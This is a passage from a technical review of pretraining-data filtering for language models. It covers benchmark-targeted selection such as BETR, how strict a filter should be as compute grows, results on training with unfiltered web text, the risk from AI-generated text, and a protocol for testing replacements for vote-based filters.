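The gain over random selection is about 10% for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one. The smaller model also trained for longer relative to its size, so the drop isn't purely an effect of scale, but it is a reason to be careful about extrapolating. Choosing the data took 12% of all computation for the smaller model and 7% for the larger. *MATES* (2024) reports shares of 21.7% and 11.5% for the earlier method at similar sizes.

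### Correlation with benchmark scores

PreSelect favours pages on which better models also predict better, and it avoids this extra training by using existing models. To test it, Shum and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens each. PreSelect's selection beat a random one by an average of 3.1 points across 15 tests, and beat DCLM's classifier by about 2. It also beat a random sample ten times as large.

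An earlier method, Perplexity Correlation, applied a similar idea to whole web domains and used around 90 models. In Shum and colleagues' comparison, it barely improved on random selection. They suggest that dropping entire domains removes too much variety and that mixing model families adds noise. A later version of the method worked on raw web text but not on an already well-filtered pool. A new filter should therefore be tested on the pool it is meant to improve, since almost any sensible rule looks good on raw Common Crawl.

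### Choosing pages that resemble the tests

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by Mizrahi and colleagues, goes furthest in this direction. Its method, BETR, works as follows:

1. Turn about 14,000 benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. For each question, rank all the sampled pages by similarity.
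3. Give each page the best rank that any question assigned to it.
4. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample, then use it to score the whole pool.

The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, and the researchers removed web text that overlapped with the test questions. BETR reached the same scores as earlier filters with 36% to 55% of the computation. Mizrahi and colleagues base this result on more than 500 models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

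They also replaced the benchmark questions with ordinary reference sets. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over ten standard tests.

| Texts that the selected pages should resemble | Average score |
|---|---|
| Code from GitHub | 52.3 |
| Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| None (no filter) | 56.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 56.3 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 60.2 |
| DeepMind's school mathematics exercises | 60.4 |
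| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

A program generated the mathematics exercises, so no reader voted for them, yet they worked as well as the reference set that includes ELI5's top answers. This is good evidence that a reference set doesn't need votes, at least for models judged on standard tests. Posts from Stack Exchange, which also has votes and human experts, hardly helped. Perhaps short questions with direct answers are what helps, which is also the format of the tests.

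BETR's results also show why comparing the pages that two filters select can't settle whether a replacement works. DCLM's classifier and the version of BETR aimed at the 39 other benchmarks had only 32% of their top pages in common, yet they produced almost equally good models. If a builder retrains a classifier without a human signal and few pages switch between kept and discarded, the signal hardly matters. If many pages switch, the builder still needs an ablation to find out whether the model gets worse.

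### How targeting benchmarks bends a corpus

The obvious objection to BETR is that it selects text to suit the benchmarks used to score the model. Mizrahi and colleagues tested this by scoring 7-billion-parameter models, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, on both groups of benchmarks.

| Filter | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the ten standard tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
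| BETR aimed at the 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |

The version aimed at the ten standard tests gained 1.7 points on them and lost 2.1 on the others. A builder who looked only at the ten standard tests would have chosen the filter that does worst on the other tests. Aiming the filter at many varied tests caused no such loss.

Choosing data to suit a single test distorts the model much more. In shorter training runs, a model trained on data resembling PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks, scored 82.6 on PIQA and 27.0 on MMLU. A model trained on data resembling MMLU scored 74.1 on PIQA and 53.0 on MMLU. The beekeeper's page on moving a hive would presumably do well under the PIQA filter and badly under the MMLU one.

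The harm also depends on the method. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared BETR with another filter that targeted the same seven tests. When both selected from FineWeb-Edu, BETR was 1.2 points behind on those tests and, judging by the published averages, about 4 points behind on four tests that neither filter targeted.

Influence scoring has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the target task. *OPUS* (2026), which uses gradients to pick documents during training, takes its target from 30 million tokens of web text chosen as most similar to benchmark questions. Even DCLM's classifier is partly fitted to benchmarks, since Li and colleagues chose its reference set by trying several and comparing CORE scores. Any builder who picks the winner of an ablation is to some degree fitting the filter to the tests used to compare the options. The best protection is to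 keep some tests out of every earlier decision.

### How much to keep

A strict filter raises the average score of the text but leaves less of it. In DCLM's experiments at 6.9 billion parameters, keeping the top 10% of pages gave a CORE score of 41.0, 15% gave 39.8 and 20% gave 38.7. But Gao warned in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) that aggressive filtering can make a model worse on many tasks. Gao suspected the cause was Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Nait Saada and colleagues later found that strict filtering can remove common kinds of good text.

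The best threshold becomes looser as models grow. Mizrahi and colleagues compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the tokens in Nemotron-CC, and summarised the result as

best percentage to keep ≈ 0.00004 × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations in the training run. The formula gives 4% for 10²⁰ operations, 13% for 10²² and 22% for 10²³. Ten thousand times as much computation therefore allows the builder to keep ten times as much text. If the curve continued, it would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a long way beyond the experiments, and Nemotron-CC had already lost its worst pages, so "100%" here doesn't mean the raw web. The threshold also loosens much more slowly if the builder trains a model of fixed size on more text, as companies often do to keep the finished model cheap to run.

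Reflection found the same trend while building Beam. It sorted English web text into 20 tiers by quality. The smallest test models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. The final run was much larger, so the team kept nine.

After filtering, a builder can repeat the better pages more often than the others. Olmo 3's developers found that this worked better than a flat cut, which repeats every page above the threshold the same number of times. When Reflection tested the idea on the nine tiers it had kept, repeating the best tiers about twice and the lower ones less often was roughly 10% more efficient than repeating all nine equally. This approach also limits the damage from a wrong score, because a good page that the classifier underrates may still appear once instead of being removed.

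A page with a low general quality score can still be excellent for a particular purpose. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) applied a second filter to pages just below the usual top tier and kept about a tenth of them. A model trained on those pages had 13.7% lower prediction error on two coding tests than one trained on the top tier without the second filter. After the second filter, pages from further down, which builders often discard, also gave 11 to 12% lower error than the top tier. Because the top tier didn't get the same second filter, the result doesn't prove that the lower tiers are better, but it does show that a low general score alone is a poor reason to delete a page permanently.

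Surface rules can be too strict for whole subjects. Reflection found that a widely used set of them, from DeepMind's MassiveWeb corpus, would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens from the mathematics, science and code pages in Beam's final mix.

### Training on everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a builder with enough computing power needs a filter at all. They took a random 670 million tokens from DCLM's raw pool of Common Crawl text and made five filtered versions.

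| Version | Share of tokens kept | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline's full pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

They then trained models of 15 million to one billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as many times as was useful. They measured how well the models predicted text from three other collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of AI-written textbooks and articles. All three consist of clean text, so the test didn't obviously favour the unfiltered version.

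With little computation, the unfiltered text was the worst choice. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better with unfiltered text than with the four looser filters. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions. Scores on three ordinary benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

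DCLM's pipeline still produced a worse model than the unfiltered text and the looser filters did when Mohri and colleagues gave it 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left. They increased the amount because 14 million tokens is very little text for a model with a billion parameters, which makes the earlier comparison seem unfair to the pipeline.

They also added two kinds of deliberate junk: random strings of letters, and extra web pages with their words in random order. Both hurt small models. Larger models mostly recovered from the random strings and benefited from the shuffled pages, presumably because a page that mentions "France" and "Paris" together is informative in any order. In one test, the model with 330 million parameters did better when trained on real text plus twice as much shuffled text than on the real text alone.

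A possible explanation is that a large model can learn junk separately. If a page begins with random letters, the model can predict more random letters without changing its predictions for normal prose. A small model lacks the capacity for this, so the junk interferes with everything else it learns. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple linear model, though not for language models.

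### The projected cost of using no filter

As the pool grows, the unfiltered text needs much more computation to outperform the filtered text. With a one-billion-parameter model, it overtook the text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model trained on the largest pool never did better with the unfiltered text.

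Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens and got about 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that the largest known training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, 2,000 times fewer, and cite a forecast that they will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

They made the projection in two ways that give about the same total compute but imply very different model sizes. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. At 600 training tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations are enough to train a model with 17 trillion parameters on about 42 passes through the pool. With four passes, the same compute implies around 170 trillion parameters. The largest pool in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the full one, so even the exponent in 10³⁰ is uncertain.

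The projection covers only RefinedWeb's rules. The team didn't run larger-scale tests of how much computation it would take to beat DCLM's classifier or an LLM judge. For now, the practical lesson is to filter less strictly as the computing budget grows. A builder who stores the discarded pages can return to them when a larger run makes them useful.

### Why AI-generated text could change the result

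The raw pool ends before 2023, so it contains very little AI-generated text, and Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether such text would do harm. Their experiments with junk text can't settle this, because random letters and shuffled words are easy to recognise. A fluent article with the wrong instructions for moving a hive looks just like one with the right instructions, so even a very large model can't learn the two separately. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text that looks identical to good text could harm a model, but argue that the web contained little of it.

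To check, they searched the pool for pages related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Results for the other three subjects were similar or better. These are exam subjects, for which textbooks and encyclopedias supply plenty of correct pages, so the results could be worse for hobbies or product advice.

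Their theory gives a way to estimate when filtering for truth is worthwhile. Let P be the share of relevant pages with the right answer, with φ and ψ again the chances that the filter keeps a right page and a wrong one. For an idealised model that answers in proportion to the pages it has read, the filter lowers the prediction error by

gain = −ln( P + (1 − P) × ψ/φ )

The astronomy figures give P = 2.03 / 2.17, or about 0.94. The second row below assumes that AI-written articles have reduced P to 0.6.

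| Share of right pages | Perfect filter (ψ/φ = 0) | Weak filter (ψ/φ = 0.94) | Filter blind to truth (ψ/φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 |

The ratio of 0.94 comes from StarCoder2's rules, applied to defective code. On the old web, even a perfect filter would help little, which fits the main result of *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. On a web with many fluently written errors, a filter that selects for accuracy would be valuable, but one that selects for style would still be almost useless. A very strict filter could do harm if it removed nearly all the correct pages on a subject and kept a few incorrect ones.

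So the experiment weakens the case for filters that mainly remove ugly text, but not the case for using evidence that a page's content is correct. Repeating it with a crawl from 2026 would show whether the result still holds, and a pool of 670 million tokens is small enough for a university team to work with.

### A protocol for replacing a human signal

A builder who wants to replace a filter based on votes, links or citations could proceed as follows.

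1. **Compare four selections of the same size.** Use a random sample, the existing filter, the existing filter with only the human signal removed, and the replacement. For DCLM's classifier, the third selection would use random ELI5 answers instead of the top ones.

2. **Make each selection from an old crawl and a new one.** Crawls from 2021 and 2026 would do, with identical cleaning. Remove copies of the test questions from both, because a newer crawl has had more time to collect them.

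3. **Start with small models and repeat the runs.** Training 1.4-billion-parameter models three times on each of the eight datasets would take 5,760 hours on an H100. The repeats show how much scores vary by chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.33, so a lead of 0.3 means nothing.

4. **Check the result at larger sizes.** Training models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with the existing filter and the replacement, on both crawls, would take another 17,760 hours. Shrink the pools so that the models repeat text as often as the final model will. Try at least two thresholds, since a threshold that suits a small model is probably too strict for a large one.

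5. **Include tests that nobody used to design the filters.** Some should cover practical advice and events after 2022. Also measure how well each model predicts recent text that people are known to have written, such as posts by hobbyists who agreed to take part. Standard exams may not reveal that a filter has removed this kind of writing.

6. **Plant some errors.** Write a few hundred pairs of pages that differ only in whether a made-up fact agrees with a reference page, and add them to the pool. Count how many of each kind the filter keeps, then ask the trained models about those facts. This measures ψ/φ directly.

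7. **Compare the gains over the random sample, not just the scores.** The two crawls differ in many ways, so a lower score on the new one doesn't by itself mean that the filter has got worse.

Suppose the small models give these CORE scores:

| Selection | 2021 crawl | 2026 crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| Existing filter | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Existing filter without votes | 29.9 | 27.4 |
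| Replacement | 29.5 | 29.0 |

Between the old crawl and the new one, the existing filter's gain over the random sample shrank from 2.5 points to 1.0, while the replacement's grew from 2.0 to 2.5. Removing votes changes the score by only 0.1 in either crawl, so votes don't explain the shift. The builder could keep the existing filter for the old crawl, use the replacement for the new one if it also does better with the larger models and on the unused tests, and stop paying for vote data.
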